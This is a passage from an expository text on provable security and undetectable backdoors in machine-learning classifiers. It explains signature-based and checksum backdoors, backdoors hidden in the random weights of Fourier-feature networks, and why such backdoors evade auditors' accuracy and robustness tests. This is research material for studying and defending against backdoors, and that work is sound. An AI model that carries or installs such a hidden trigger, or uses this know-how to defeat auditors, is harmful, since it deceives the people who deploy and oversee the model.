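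A simple cipher illustrates the steps. To encrypt a message m, the sender computes m ⊕ G(s), where G is a pseudorandom generator and s is a secret random seed. Suppose D can distinguish encryptions of m_0 from encryptions of m_1 with advantage ε. We use D to build an algorithm R that receives a string y and has to decide whether y is an output of G or uniformly random:

1. R flips a fair coin to get a bit c.
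2. It gives m_c ⊕ y to D.
3. It outputs 1 if D's guess equals c, and 0 otherwise.

If y is uniformly random, then m_c ⊕ y is uniformly random whatever c is, so D guesses c correctly with probability ½. If y is an output of G, then D receives an encryption of m_c and guesses correctly with probability ½ + ε/2 (after reversing its guesses if necessary). R therefore has advantage ε/2 and takes barely longer than D, so a good attack on the cipher would give a good attack on the generator.

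A reduction can lose much more than a factor of 2. Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, measure the loss by the tightness gap,

(t'/ε') ÷ (t/ε).

The ratio t/ε is a rough measure of the work an attack takes, since an attack that rarely succeeds has to be repeated. The gap is about 2 for the cipher and about k for the hybrid argument, if drawing the extra samples takes little time compared with running D. Reductions with a gap close to 1 are called tight. With a gap of 2^40, the proof guarantees only that attacking the scheme is at least 2^(−40) times as hard as solving the underlying problem. If solving the problem takes 2^128 steps, attacking the scheme is guaranteed to take only 2^88. To guarantee 2^128 steps for the scheme, the designer needs an instance of the problem that takes 2^168 steps to solve, which usually means longer keys and a slower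 scheme.

A large gap sometimes means only that nobody has found a better proof, but it can also correspond to a real attack, as it does for message authentication codes. Such a code is a short tag, computed with a secret key, that shows who sent a message. To extend a security proof from one user to n users, the natural reduction guesses which user the attacker will target. The guess is right with probability 1/n, so the gap is a factor of n. Chatterjee, Menezes and Sarkar (2012) show in *Another look at tightness* that designers who ignore this gap can end up with too little security. An attacker can collect all n users' tags on the same message, then compute the tag under each guessed key and compare it with the whole collection. With 80-bit keys and 2^20 users, the attacker expects to find some user's key after about 2^60 guesses instead of 2^80.

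Concrete security states the definition with an explicit time limit t and bound ε on the advantage, so these losses can be calculated. If two distributions are (t, ε)-indistinguishable and drawing one sample takes r steps, the hybrid argument shows that k samples from one are (t − kr, kε)-indistinguishable from k samples from the other. For example, let t = 2^80, ε = 2^(−40), k = 2^20 and r = 2^20. The extra samples take 2^40 steps, a tiny part of 2^80, but the bound on the advantage rises from 2^(−40) to 2^(−20).

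### Properties that carry over

Computational indistinguishability also gives information about properties that a proof never mentions. Let X_0 and X_1 be indistinguishable, and let T be any efficient test that outputs 1 if a sample has some property and 0 if it doesn't. T takes a sample and outputs a bit, so it is a distinguisher. Its advantage must be negligible, which means that

|Pr[T(X_0) = 1] − Pr[T(X_1) = 1]|

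is negligible. Whatever T tests for, the property is almost equally common under both distributions.

This also works for numerical scores. Suppose an efficient procedure gives each sample a score between 0 and 1. A distinguisher can compute the score and output 1 with that probability. Its overall probability of outputting 1 is the average score, so the average scores under the two indistinguishable distributions differ by a negligible amount.

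Goldwasser and colleagues use this fact to conclude that a model with an undetectable backdoor must be about as accurate as an honestly trained one. Suppose honest training always gives a loan classifier with at least 95% accuracy. The bank tests a purchased classifier on 10,000 held-out applications and accepts it if it gets at least 93% of them right. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, an honest classifier fails this test with probability at most

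exp(−2 × 10,000 × 0.02²) = e^(−8), or about one in 3,000.

A backdoored classifier must then fail the bank's test with at most a negligibly higher probability, because the test could otherwise distinguish it from an honest one. A classifier with a true accuracy below 91% would nearly always fail, so at most about one in 3,000 backdoored classifiers, plus a negligible fraction, can be that inaccurate. With more test data, the bank could narrow these margins. Because of indistinguishability, the dishonest trainer doesn't need a separate proof that the backdoored model will pass the bank's checks.

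The test doesn't have to exist yet. If someone invents a polynomial-time benchmark next year, honest and backdoored models will get almost the same average score on it. However, the test may use only what the distinguisher receives. A proof for black-box access covers accuracy, which needs only queries, but it doesn't cover a test that reads the weights. The bank must also be able to obtain labelled examples.

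Two indistinguishable distributions can differ in a property that has no efficient test. For strings, one such property is being an output of a pseudorandom generator. Similarly, every backdoored classifier could have a nearby trigger for each input while no honest classifier has any. If the two kinds of classifier are indistinguishable, no efficient test can determine whether such triggers exist.

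### Negligible, vanishing and constant bounds

Not every proof gives a negligible bound. Some show only that the advantage tends to zero as n grows, and others that it stays below a fixed constant. Marcussen and colleagues use the term "weak indistinguishability" for cases where the bound is at least 1/p(n) for some polynomial p but still holds for distinguishers of more than polynomial size. Some results on backdoors hidden from someone who can read the weights have non-negligible bounds.

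| Bound on the advantage | Type | Value at n = 10,000 | Samples at which the k-fold bound reaches 1 | n needed for a bound of 2^(−40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^(−√n) | negligible | 8 × 10^(−31) | 1.3 × 10^30 | 1,600 |
| 1/√n | tends to zero | 0.01 | 100 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| 1/10 | constant | 0.1 | 10 | none |

A negligible bound stays negligible after any polynomial number of samples. The bound 1/√n becomes useless after √n samples, and making it as small as 2^(−40) would require n = 2^80, which is impractically large. For a single sample, though, even the constant bound is quite restrictive, since it limits the distinguisher to a win rate of 55%.

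### How many trials a distinguisher needs

An advantage of 0.1 becomes far more useful with repeated trials. Suppose D outputs 1 with probability p_0 on samples from X_0 and p_1 on samples from X_1, where p_1 = p_0 + ε. Given N independent samples from the same distribution, we run D on each and count how often it outputs 1. If the fraction is above the midpoint (p_0 + p_1)/2, we guess X_1, and otherwise we guess X_0. The guess is wrong only if the fraction strays from its expected value by at least ε/2, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of this by

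exp(−2N × (ε/2)²) = exp(−Nε²/2).

Taking N ≈ 9.2/ε² samples is enough to be right 99% of the time. That is about 920 samples for ε = 0.1 and 92,000 for ε = 0.01. For ε = 2^(−40) it is about 10^25, which is far too many to collect. If p_0 and p_1 are unknown, the distinguisher can estimate them by running D on samples of its own, which multiplies the number of trials by a constant.

Some pairs need far fewer samples than this. Suppose X_0 always gives 0, while X_1 gives 1 with probability ε. Seeing a single 1 settles the question, and about 1/ε samples are usually enough to see one. For a fair coin and a coin with heads probability ½ + ε, about 1/ε² flips are necessary. The statistical distance is ε in both cases, so it cannot determine the number of samples by itself. The squared Hellinger distance,

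½ × Σ (√X_0(x) − √X_1(x))²,

does distinguish them. It is about ε/2 in the first example and ε²/2 in the second, and the number of samples needed without a time limit is its inverse, up to a constant factor. Marcussen and colleagues prove a version for efficient distinguishers. They replace X_0 and X_1 with two distributions that small circuits cannot tell from the originals, chosen to be as close together as possible in Hellinger distance. The inverse of their squared distance then gives the number of samples, again up to a constant factor. For a pseudorandom generator and the uniform distribution, both replacements can be uniform, so the distance is 0 and no feasible number of samples is enough.

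Someone testing a model has difficulty getting independent samples. A bank that has bought one classifier has only one sample. Suppose that 10% of backdoored classifiers have a visible defect in their weights and no honest classifier does. Checking for the defect then has an advantage of 0.1. If the bank's classifier is backdoored but lacks the defect, repeating the check will not help. But with 44 independently backdoored classifiers, the chance that at least one has the defect is 99%.

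More queries to the same model help when the tester's success depends on which query it chooses. If a classifier gives visibly wrong answers on 1% of random inputs, one query has a 1% chance of finding such an answer, and 459 queries have a 99% chance. A security proof already covers this repetition, because it bounds the advantage of every efficient distinguisher, and an algorithm that makes 459 queries is still efficient.

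A large customer could pay for many training runs, or a regulator could collect models from many of a vendor's customers. The models are independent samples only if the vendor trains each with fresh randomness and treats them all alike, and a dishonest vendor could backdoor only the one that matters. If each backdoored model has its own key and the single-model advantage is negligible, the hybrid argument shows that a regulator with a thousand models still has a negligible advantage. If the single-model advantage were only bounded by a constant such as 0.1, the proof would not rule out a regulator who can almost always tell whether the models are backdoored.

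### Fixed sizes and unproved assumptions

Critics have objected that asymptotic theorems imply nothing about a system of a particular size. Koblitz and Menezes use the Blum–Blum–Shub generator to show how such theorems can mislead people. The generator repeatedly squares a number modulo N, where N is the product of two large primes, and outputs a few bits each time. An asymptotic theorem shows that on the order of log log N bits per squaring are safe. For a 768-bit N, log₂ log₂ N is about 9.6, and some people concluded that 9 bits per squaring were safe. When Koblitz and Menezes put these numbers into one of the best concrete bounds, the limit on the attacker's running time came out as a huge negative number, so the bound guaranteed no security.

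Koblitz and Menezes make the same complaint about Regev's theorem on learning with errors. For one reasonable choice of parameters, the reduction turns an algorithm that takes time T into a quantum algorithm for lattice problems that takes time 2^504 × T. Even a fast algorithm for learning with errors would then yield a lattice algorithm so slow that its existence would hardly surprise anyone. Chris Peikert had described such reductions as a "hard-and-fast guarantee", which Koblitz and Menezes consider misleading for practical systems.

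One reply is to calculate the concrete bounds, which is part of the programme of applying provable security to practical protocols that Bellare describes in *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security*. These calculations can also go wrong. In 2006 Bellare published a concrete proof for NMAC, a message authentication code built from a hash function, and concluded that with SHA-1 it was secure up to about 2^60 queries. Koblitz and Menezes found that the proof used an algorithm with two built-in messages that exist but that nobody knows how to find, so the assumption about the hash function also had to hold against attackers with built-in data. Such attackers can do much better than guessing keys. For example, they can query an input on which one output bit is unusually biased across all keys. With these attackers included, the proof guaranteed security for at most 2^30 queries.

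Another reply is that an asymptotic proof supports the general design, and designers can choose the key length by studying the best known attacks. The designers of the signature scheme MQDSS took this approach and acknowledged that their proof did not cover specific parameters. They aimed for a scheme that would take 2^128 operations to break, but in 2019 Daniel Kales and Greg Zaverucha found a way to forge signatures in about 2^95. The attack still takes exponential time, so it doesn't contradict the proof.

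Theorists have also defended the value of proofs in general. In *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, Goldreich calls an earlier version of Koblitz and Menezes's criticism "utterly wrong" and argues that their real objection is to rigorous analysis. Koblitz and Menezes deny this and say they oppose only the exaggerated claims that accompany proofs. *The Swift-Boating of Modern Cryptography*, a blog post, points out that theoretical constructions too slow to use have led to design rules that practical systems follow, such as the rule that public-key encryption must be randomised.

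The other common objection is that the hardness assumptions are unproved. This is unavoidable, because by Goldreich's equivalence, an unconditional proof that two efficiently samplable, statistically distant distributions are computationally indistinguishable would settle P versus NP. But some assumptions have much more evidence than others. Koblitz and Menezes list several that failed soon after publication. One encryption scheme based on a new problem about quadratic equations claimed 80-bit security, but attackers recovered its private keys in 5 minutes for one set of parameters and 30 minutes for another. Four variants of an assumption about multilinear maps, a tool for advanced cryptography, turned out to be false. Koblitz and Menezes also argue that researchers have little incentive to study an artificial problem that matters to only one scheme, since the scheme's designers can respond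 to an attack by switching to a slightly different problem.

Cryptographers reply that reductions let them base many schemes on a few problems, so that breaking any of the schemes would mean solving a problem that many experts have tried and failed to solve. This argument is strong for one-way functions. If none existed, every digital signature scheme would be breakable, so a backdoor proof that assumes only that one-way functions exist needs no stronger assumption than ordinary digital signatures do. The argument is weaker for a problem invented for a single proof. Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Kalai warn of an extreme case, in which the assumption is that the scheme itself is secure.

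## Defining an undetectable backdoor and proving it against query access

The first backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues construct works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist. In their loan example, a bank pays an outside company, Snoogle, to train a classifier that takes an applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount as input. Snoogle has to deliver an accurate model to pass the bank's tests, but it could also build in a secret way to get any application approved. It could then sell a "profile-cleaning" service, telling customers which few bits of their application to change, such as the last digits of the requested amount.

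Whether the bank could notice the backdoor depends on what an honest model would look like and how much of Snoogle's model the bank can inspect. The definition specifies both.

### Backdoor, Activate and the key

The definition uses three algorithms, all of which run in probabilistic polynomial time:

- Train is the honest procedure. It draws labelled examples from a data distribution P and returns a classifier h, which maps every input to −1 or 1.
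- Backdoor draws examples from the same P and returns a classifier ĥ together with a backdoor key bk.
- Activate takes an input x and the key bk, and returns a changed input x'.

Backdoor and Activate form a γ-backdoor if Activate changes inputs only slightly and the change reverses the classifier's decision:

‖x − Activate(x; bk)‖ ≤ γ,

ĥ(Activate(x; bk)) = −ĥ(x).

The second condition must hold for every x in a specified set, which in the constructions below contains all inputs. The number γ bounds the size of the change under whatever measure one chooses, such as the number of changed coordinates or the Euclidean distance. The key may contain a full copy of ĥ, so Activate can use the model to choose the change. For models that output a number between −1 and 1, Activate also receives a target of −1 or 1, and the output on the changed input must be within some β of that target.

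A backdoor is undetectable if, for every data distribution P, the classifiers that Backdoor returns are computationally indistinguishable from those that Train returns. The two earlier conditions do not require the backdoor to be hidden. For example, a classifier that reverses its normal decision whenever the requested amount ends in 77 cents would meet both, but a bank employee could discover the backdoor by chance.

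Train therefore supplies the reference distribution, and a backdoor can be undetectable only with respect to a particular Train. If the bank ordered a linear model and Snoogle delivers a deep network, the bank can see the difference by opening the file. The choice of Train can also make a result less impressive than it sounds. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) uses the same definition for much larger models, but *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that the honest models in the 2024 paper must already contain deliberately scrambled circuits, which ordinary training does not produce. In practice there may be no usable reference distribution. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) observes that a pre-trained model has fixed weights whose distribution nobody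 knows in closed form, so someone inspecting them has no natural null hypothesis to test.

### Three levels of access

Goldwasser and colleagues define three versions of undetectability, which differ in what the distinguisher D receives.

With statistics only, D sees averages over the data. For every function q in some allowed class, the definition requires

|E[q(h(X), Y)] − E[q(ĥ(X), Y)]| ≤ ε,

where (X, Y) is a random labelled example and the average also runs over the randomness of training. If q is 1 when the prediction differs from the label and 0 otherwise, the average is the error rate. This version fits a customer who only ever sees performance figures.

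With black-box access, D can query the model on inputs of its choice, and

|Pr[D^h(1^n) = 1] − Pr[D^ĥ(1^n) = 1]|

must be negligible. This is the oracle game for pseudorandom functions with classifiers in place of functions.

With white-box access, D receives the complete description of the model, including the architecture and every weight, and

|Pr[D(h) = 1] − Pr[D(ĥ) = 1]|

must be negligible. In the lecture notes *Backdoors in ML Models* by Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu (2026), the distinguisher also receives the training data in both the black-box and the white-box game.

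White-box undetectability implies black-box undetectability, because anyone with the model's full description can run it to answer their own queries. Black-box undetectability implies the statistical version for any efficiently computable q with values between 0 and 1, provided D can draw labelled examples. D can then compute q efficiently, so the averages of q for honest and backdoored models can differ only negligibly.

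Neither implication can be reversed. Suppose every honest classifier rejects a blank application and every backdoored one approves it. If blank applications never occur in the data, the backdoor doesn't change any average over the data, but a single query with a blank application exposes it. The signature backdoor below shows that black-box undetectability doesn't imply white-box undetectability.

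Averages over test data have a further weakness, which is that the inputs may change once the model is in use. Nobody in the bank's test set has bought a cleaned profile, but many later applicants might have. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, puts a number on the resulting error. Let triggers have probability ε in the test data and δ in use, and let L be the difference in average loss between triggered and other inputs. For any method of estimating the loss in use from m random test inputs, there is a model on which the expected error of the estimate is at least

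(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m.

With ε = 10^(−9), m = 10,000, δ = 5% and L = 1, this is about 1.25 percentage points. More test data of the same kind would barely help, since m would have to approach a billion before the second factor fell noticeably.

### A checksum as a warm-up

Goldwasser and colleagues first describe a backdoor that uses no cryptography. Its secret key is a list of n random bits. The backdoored model ĥ divides the coordinates of an input into n groups and computes whether the number of non-negative coordinates in each group is odd or even. If all n results match the key, one further coordinate determines the output. Otherwise, ĥ gives the same output as the original classifier h.

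For any fixed input, each group matches its secret bit with probability ½, so the input triggers the backdoor by accident with probability 2^(−n). The key holder can make any input match by changing the sign of at most one coordinate per group. Setting the output takes one more change, for a total of at most n + 1.

This simple backdoor is already black-box undetectable, and the proof needs no hardness assumption. Fix a classifier h and the coin tosses of a distinguisher D that makes at most m queries. When D queries h, its queries form a fixed list that does not depend on the secret bits. When D queries ĥ, it makes the same queries and gets the same answers until one of them matches all n bits. Each query on the list matches with probability 2^(−n), so the probability of any match, and therefore D's advantage, is at most m × 2^(−n). For n = 128 and a trillion queries, the bound is about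 3 × 10^(−27). It holds regardless of D's running time. Srivastava proves the same kind of bound (the number of queries times the trigger probability) for triggers selected by a random hash function.

The checksum's secret is easy to learn. Anyone who can read the model can find the n secret bits and use the backdoor. Even without the model, someone who knows the groups can learn the bits from a single changed application, because its n odd-or-even results are the secret bits. Snoogle's first customer could therefore set up a rival profile-cleaning service. Digital signatures prevent this, which is their main advantage over the checksum.

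### Non-replicability

Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor non-replicable if seeing backdoored inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. Their formal definition compares two attackers, neither of whom has the key. Both receive the complete description of ĥ and try to produce two inputs within distance γ of each other on which ĥ gives different outputs.

- The real attacker can also submit inputs x_1, …, x_q of its choice, one after another, and receive the backdoored version Activate(x_i; bk) of each.
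- The ideal attacker receives no backdoored inputs.

The backdoor is non-replicable if for every efficient real attacker there is an efficient ideal attacker such that

Pr[real attacker succeeds] − Pr[ideal attacker succeeds]

is at most negligible.

The definition compares real and ideal attackers because many honestly trained classifiers have pairs like this that an ordinary search can find. Suppose such a search succeeds 30% of the time on ĥ. A real attacker who also succeeds 30% of the time has learned nothing useful from the backdoored inputs, but one who succeeds 80% of the time has learned something if no ideal attacker can match that rate. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues phrase the property more simply in their lecture notes, requiring that no attacker without the key can find such a pair. The ordinary search would violate that requirement even though its success has nothing to do with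 the backdoor.

The definition also has to stop the real attacker from handing back what it was given. For example, the attacker could submit x_1, receive x_1', change an unimportant part of x_1 to get a new input u, and present the pair (u, x_1'). Goldwasser and colleagues therefore require that the second input of the pair isn't one the attacker received. As worded, this rule still allows the pair (x_1', x_1), because the attacker submitted x_1 but did not receive it. The proof below uses a stricter rule that closes this loophole by banning received inputs from both positions.

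### The signature theorem

The theorem states that if one-way functions exist, every training procedure Train has a backdoor that is both black-box undetectable and non-replicable. It assumes one-way functions because they are enough to build digital signatures, which have a secret signing key and a public verification key.

Let inputs be strings of d bits, and read each one as (w, y, σ), where w is the main content, y is a single bit and σ is a string as long as a signature, n bits. The backdoored model is

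- ĥ(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y),
- ĥ(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

The model contains the verification key, and the backdoor key is the signing key. Activate sets y to the desired output and replaces σ with a signature of (w, y). It changes at most n + 1 bits, so the Euclidean distance between the old and new inputs is at most √(n + 1).

To prove black-box undetectability, we turn any distinguisher D into a forger F for the signature scheme. F receives only the verification key.

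1. F runs Train to obtain an honest classifier h.
2. It runs D and answers every query with h.
3. It checks whether each query contains a valid signature. If one does, F outputs the signed message and stops.

If D runs on h and on ĥ with the same coin tosses, it gets identical answers until it queries an input with a valid signature. Its final outputs can differ only if it makes such a query, so its advantage is at most the probability that it makes one. This is exactly the probability that F produces a forgery, which is negligible because the signature scheme is unforgeable, so D's advantage is negligible too.

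The reduction is tight. Verification is public, so F can check each of D's queries for a forgery and never has to guess which one to use. F runs for as long as D does, plus one training run and one signature check per query. So if no forger with the available computing time succeeds with probability above 2^(−100), no distinguisher with slightly less time has an advantage above 2^(−100), however many queries it makes in that time.

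The same argument proves more than the definition requires. Even if F gave D the full description of ĥ, including the verification key, D could not find an input on which ĥ and h differ without forging a signature. In particular, ĥ and h disagree on a random loan application with negligible probability, since otherwise drawing random applications would be a way to forge signatures. With a checksum in place of the signature, D could learn how to trigger the backdoor from the description of ĥ.

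To prove non-replicability, we build an ideal attacker that does as well as a given real attacker. The ideal attacker holds ĥ but not Snoogle's signing key. It generates its own signing and verification keys, replaces the verification key inside ĥ with the new one, and runs the real attacker on the altered model. Since it has the new signing key, it can answer every request the real attacker makes for a backdoored input.

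The real attacker then outputs a pair of inputs. Except with negligible probability, neither contains a valid signature under the new key, because the rules exclude the inputs the attacker received and any other signed input would be a forgery. The altered model therefore processes both inputs with h. The original ĥ does the same, since a valid signature under Snoogle's key would also be a forgery. The pair works equally well against the original model, so the ideal attacker can output it too.

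This proof needs strong unforgeability, which also rules out finding a second signature for a message that already has one. Without it, an attacker could turn one backdoored input into another by replacing only the signature. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) repeats the argument for a version in which the signed message can be a feature of the input.

Snoogle's customers therefore can't resell the service, even if thousands of them pool their applications and obtain a copy of the model. The undetectability guarantee doesn't cover leaked applications, because the distinguisher in the black-box game has to come up with every query itself. If a customer shows the bank an application before and after cleaning, the bank can query both versions and see the decision change. A few meaningless bits would rarely change an honest classifier's decision, so one leaked pair could be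 enough to expose Snoogle.

### Short inputs, readable code and poisoned data

The theorem covers every training procedure because the proof doesn't depend on the internals of h. Aleksander Mądry, a machine-learning researcher at MIT, told Quanta Magazine for *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* (2023) that it was an elegant justification of intuitions the field already had. The theorem does, however, require inputs long enough to hold a signature. If the signature had only 20 bits, the bank could take one application and try all 2^20 possible values, about a million queries, and one of them would trigger the backdoor. The last few digits of a loan amount are therefore too short to hold a secure signature. A photograph with a million pixels has plenty of room, since the signature can go in the lowest bits of the pixels, where changes are practically invisible.

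The more serious limitation is that the backdoor is hidden only from people who query the model. In the simplest version, signature verification is a separate piece of code attached to the network. Michael Kim, one of the paper's four authors, told Quanta Magazine that it might be a few lines of Python. A bank that reads this code will find a verification key that a loan classifier doesn't need. The bank still can't produce a triggered input, but it can recognise one and delete the code.

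Goldwasser and colleagues show that the verification step for certain lattice-based signatures fits into a four-layer neural network that can run alongside the original network. The result looks more like an ordinary trained model, but they have no proof that an inspector couldn't pick out the extra part. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues state that the signature backdoor isn't white-box undetectable, because someone with the weights could inspect the verification circuit.

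The proof also assumes a dishonest trainer who can modify the model. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that someone who only supplies mislabelled training data has much less power. Kaneko considers attackers whose secret trigger condition reaches the model only through the labels of training examples. If training on those labels produces a working backdoor, the model has learned to tell triggers from other inputs. A defender with equally many labelled examples could repeat the training and gain the same ability. So if no efficient algorithm can learn the condition from labelled examples, training can't install it either.

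Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using trigger conditions that depended on a secret key. When the key was a single secret position, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the condition rose together. When the key was fully random, so that finding it meant solving a problem closely related to learning with errors, both stayed at chance. Snoogle avoids this limit because it can write the verification key directly into the model.

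However, Kaneko's result is of limited help to a defender. It assumes the defender already has labelled examples of triggers, which the bank would probably get only after an incident. It also concerns reconstructing the trigger condition rather than detecting whether a model has a backdoor.

### Adversarial examples

Honestly trained classifiers also have adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, carefully chosen changes that alter the classifier's answer. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues explain why these are hard to avoid when inputs have many coordinates. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of random d-bit strings, an inequality due to Michel Talagrand implies that almost every string is within on the order of √d bit flips of one the classifier gets wrong. For d = 1,000,000, about 3,000 flips are enough for 99% of strings. The argument assumes that the bits are independent, but the pixels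 of a real photograph are correlated.

A backdoor with a 512-bit signature needs at most 513 changes at any input length, and in general the number of changes can be as small as d^ε for any fixed ε > 0. Goldwasser and colleagues count this as one difference between backdoored inputs and natural adversarial examples. The difference is not very firm, because the √d argument shows that adversarial examples exist within a certain distance but doesn't rule out much closer ones. Goldwasser and colleagues themselves mention attacks on ordinary networks that change a single coordinate, although by a very large amount.

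The more important difference is that anyone can search for natural adversarial examples, while only the key holder can produce backdoored inputs. The definition of an undetectable backdoor doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the classifiers that Train returns have adversarial examples that are easy to find for every input. Then Backdoor can run Train and return the model along with a copy of it as the key, and Activate can use that copy to search for an adversarial example. This construction meets every condition in the definition, including white-box undetectability, but gives Snoogle no power that the bank lacks.

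In a related objection, Bogdanov and colleagues write that the 2022 paper doesn't analyse whether an outsider could find adversarial examples as strong as the key holder's. Without that analysis, they argue, it is hard to say how much the key helps. They propose measuring a backdoor's strength by comparing what the key holder can do with what the best efficient outsider can do.

How much the signature backdoor's key adds depends on Train. If the honest classifier h has adversarial examples that are easy to find, ĥ has them too, and the key adds only convenience and full control over the output. The key adds much more if Train is robust, meaning that h gives the same answer on a typical input and on every input within distance γ of it. (A classifier that gives more than one answer can't have this property for every string of bits, because some two strings that differ in a single bit must get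 different answers.) An input that is near a typical one but gets a different answer from ĥ must then contain a valid signature. Only the key holder can produce one efficiently, and can do so for any input.

### Certifying robustness

Suppose the bank asks for a robust classifier and hires an auditor to certify it using an efficient test that only queries the model. Because the backdoor is black-box undetectable, Snoogle's backdoored classifiers pass this test almost exactly as often as honestly trained robust ones, even though every input to a backdoored classifier has an adversarial example. A stricter test would reject more classifiers of both kinds.

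Accuracy doesn't have this problem because it is an average, which the auditor can estimate from random examples. Robustness is a claim about every input near a given one, so a single exception among an enormous number of neighbours makes it false. Goldwasser and colleagues stress that the argument applies to any robust training algorithm, including ones nobody has invented yet. They call it a significant roadblock to certifying robustness.

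The size of this roadblock depends on the auditor's access. Some robust training methods provide a provable upper bound on the damage that small input changes can do. An auditor who computes such a bound from the weights isn't limited to queries, so the signature theorem doesn't apply. A sound bound would not certify ĥ as robust, because the verification step lets a small input change alter the output. To defeat this auditor, Snoogle would need a backdoor that is white-box undetectable with respect to the robust training method. The argument also assumes that the auditor certifies the model as delivered, so it doesn't rule out changing the model first, for example by averaging its outputs over noisy copies of each input, and certifying the result.

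An auditor could also certify only the weaker claim that adversarial examples are infeasible to find. Goldwasser and colleagues point to earlier work by Garg, Jha, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, who used signatures to build classifiers with this property as a defence. For a backdoored version of a robust classifier, the claim would hold for anyone without the signing key, but not for Snoogle, which has the key and can make an adversarial version of any application in the time it takes to compute one signature.

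## Backdoors hidden from someone who reads the weights

Someone who reads the weights can spot the signature backdoor. To hide a backdoor from them, Snoogle needs weights that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from honestly trained ones. Goldwasser and colleagues show that this is possible for two simple kinds of neural network. Their dishonest trainer runs the honest code on the honest data and changes only how the random numbers are drawn.

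### Dishonest random numbers

The honest training procedure, Train(S; r), uses training data S and a list r of random numbers, such as random weights. An honest trainer draws r from a distribution R. A dishonest trainer runs the same procedure but draws r from another distribution, R*, which has a secret hidden in it.

Suppose a distinguisher D can tell the two kinds of trained model apart with advantage ε. We can use D to tell R* from R:

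1. Take the sample r and run Train(S; r).
2. Give the resulting model to D.
3. Output D's guess.

D receives an honest model if r came from R and a backdoored one if r came from R*. The new algorithm therefore has the same advantage ε as D, and it takes only one training run longer. So if R* and R are computationally indistinguishable, the honest and backdoored models are too.

The backdoor stays hidden even if Snoogle publishes its training data and every random number it used along with the weights, because the algorithm above has S and r and could pass both to D. The bank could also demand a cryptographic proof that Snoogle ran the agreed code on the agreed data, but Snoogle could supply a valid one because it did run that code on that data.

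The argument requires Train to use randomness, because otherwise a bank with the training data could repeat the run and compare the two files. The harder requirement is finding a suitable R*, which must look like R to anyone without the secret but give whoever holds the secret control over the finished network. Training could destroy that control by overwriting the random numbers, so both constructions use networks that keep their random first-layer weights and train only the output layer. Most networks start from random weights but then adjust all of them by gradient descent, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a hidden backdoor in the starting weights can survive that.

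### Random Fourier features

Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced random Fourier features in 2007 as a way to approximate a powerful but slower family of nonlinear methods. For an input x with d coordinates, the classifier is

h(x) = sign( Σ w_i × cos(2π(⟨g_i, x⟩ + b_i)) ),

with the sum over m features. The inner product ⟨g_i, x⟩ multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results. The entries of each g_i are independent draws from the standard bell curve, and each b_i is uniformly random between 0 and 1. Training sets only the weights w_i.

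The dishonest trainer's distribution comes from continuous learning with errors, a variant of learning with errors that uses real numbers instead of whole numbers modulo p. One sample is a pair (y, z), where y has d independent bell-curve entries and

z = γ⟨y, s⟩ + e (mod 1).

Here s is a secret direction, e is a small random error, γ is at least of order √d, and "mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part. The problem is to distinguish these pairs from pairs in which z is uniformly random and independent of y.

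Samples with the same z lie near parallel, evenly spaced sheets perpendicular to s, so researchers also call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes". For d = 10,000 and γ = 100, the sheets are 0.01 apart, while the cloud of points has a standard deviation of 1 in a typical direction. Projecting the points onto s shows stripes, but projecting them onto almost any other direction gives what looks like an ordinary bell curve. An algorithm with unlimited time could try all directions and find s from a polynomial number of samples. This distribution is therefore statistically far from the honest one, and the difference stays hidden only because the search takes too long.

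Joan Bruna, Oded Regev, Min Jae Song and Yi Tang proved that solving this problem is as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in arbitrary lattices. Other researchers proved, without relying on lattices, that algorithms restricted to estimating averages over the samples need more than polynomial effort to solve closely related problems. Goldwasser and colleagues take this as evidence that spectral methods, which several published backdoor detectors use, would fail here too.

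By the theorem, random Fourier feature training has a white-box undetectable backdoor for every data distribution if these lattice problems are hard in the worst case. For any fixed ε > 0, the key holder needs to change at most d^ε coordinates, with a total change of Euclidean length at most d^ε. With d = 1,000,000 and ε = 1/3, both limits are 100.

The key works because a cosine changes sign when its argument moves by half a turn. The hidden structure makes one fixed vector move all m features by nearly half a turn at once, so every term in the sum changes sign and the classifier's answer reverses. Because the errors e keep the move from being exactly half a turn, the proof assumes that the sum is never extremely close to zero. If this holds only for some inputs, the guarantee covers only those. In their lecture notes, Vaikuntanathan and colleagues describe a version that uses whole turns,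 so the features stay the same and the key leads from any input to a distant one with the same output.

Following the general pattern for reductions, we use a distinguisher D for the two kinds of classifier to build an algorithm that distinguishes the two kinds of samples. The algorithm receives a batch of samples, either all honest or all from the distribution with the hidden direction. It turns them into the first layer, trains the output layer on the data, and passes the finished classifier to D. All the features share a secret s, so the hybrid argument can't extend hardness from one sample to m. The assumption therefore has to cover many samples with a common secret, as the ordinary learning with errors assumption does.

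Like the checksum backdoor, this one is easy to copy. The key holder adds the same vector to every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can recover the key by subtraction.

### Random ReLU networks and sparse PCA

Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units. A ReLU unit replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Here the hard problem is sparse principal component analysis, or sparse PCA. The task is to decide which of two distributions produced t given vectors in d dimensions:

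- the standard bell-curve distribution N(0, I), with variance 1 in every direction, or
- N(0, I + θvvᵀ), with variance 1 + θ in a secret direction v and 1 in all perpendicular directions.

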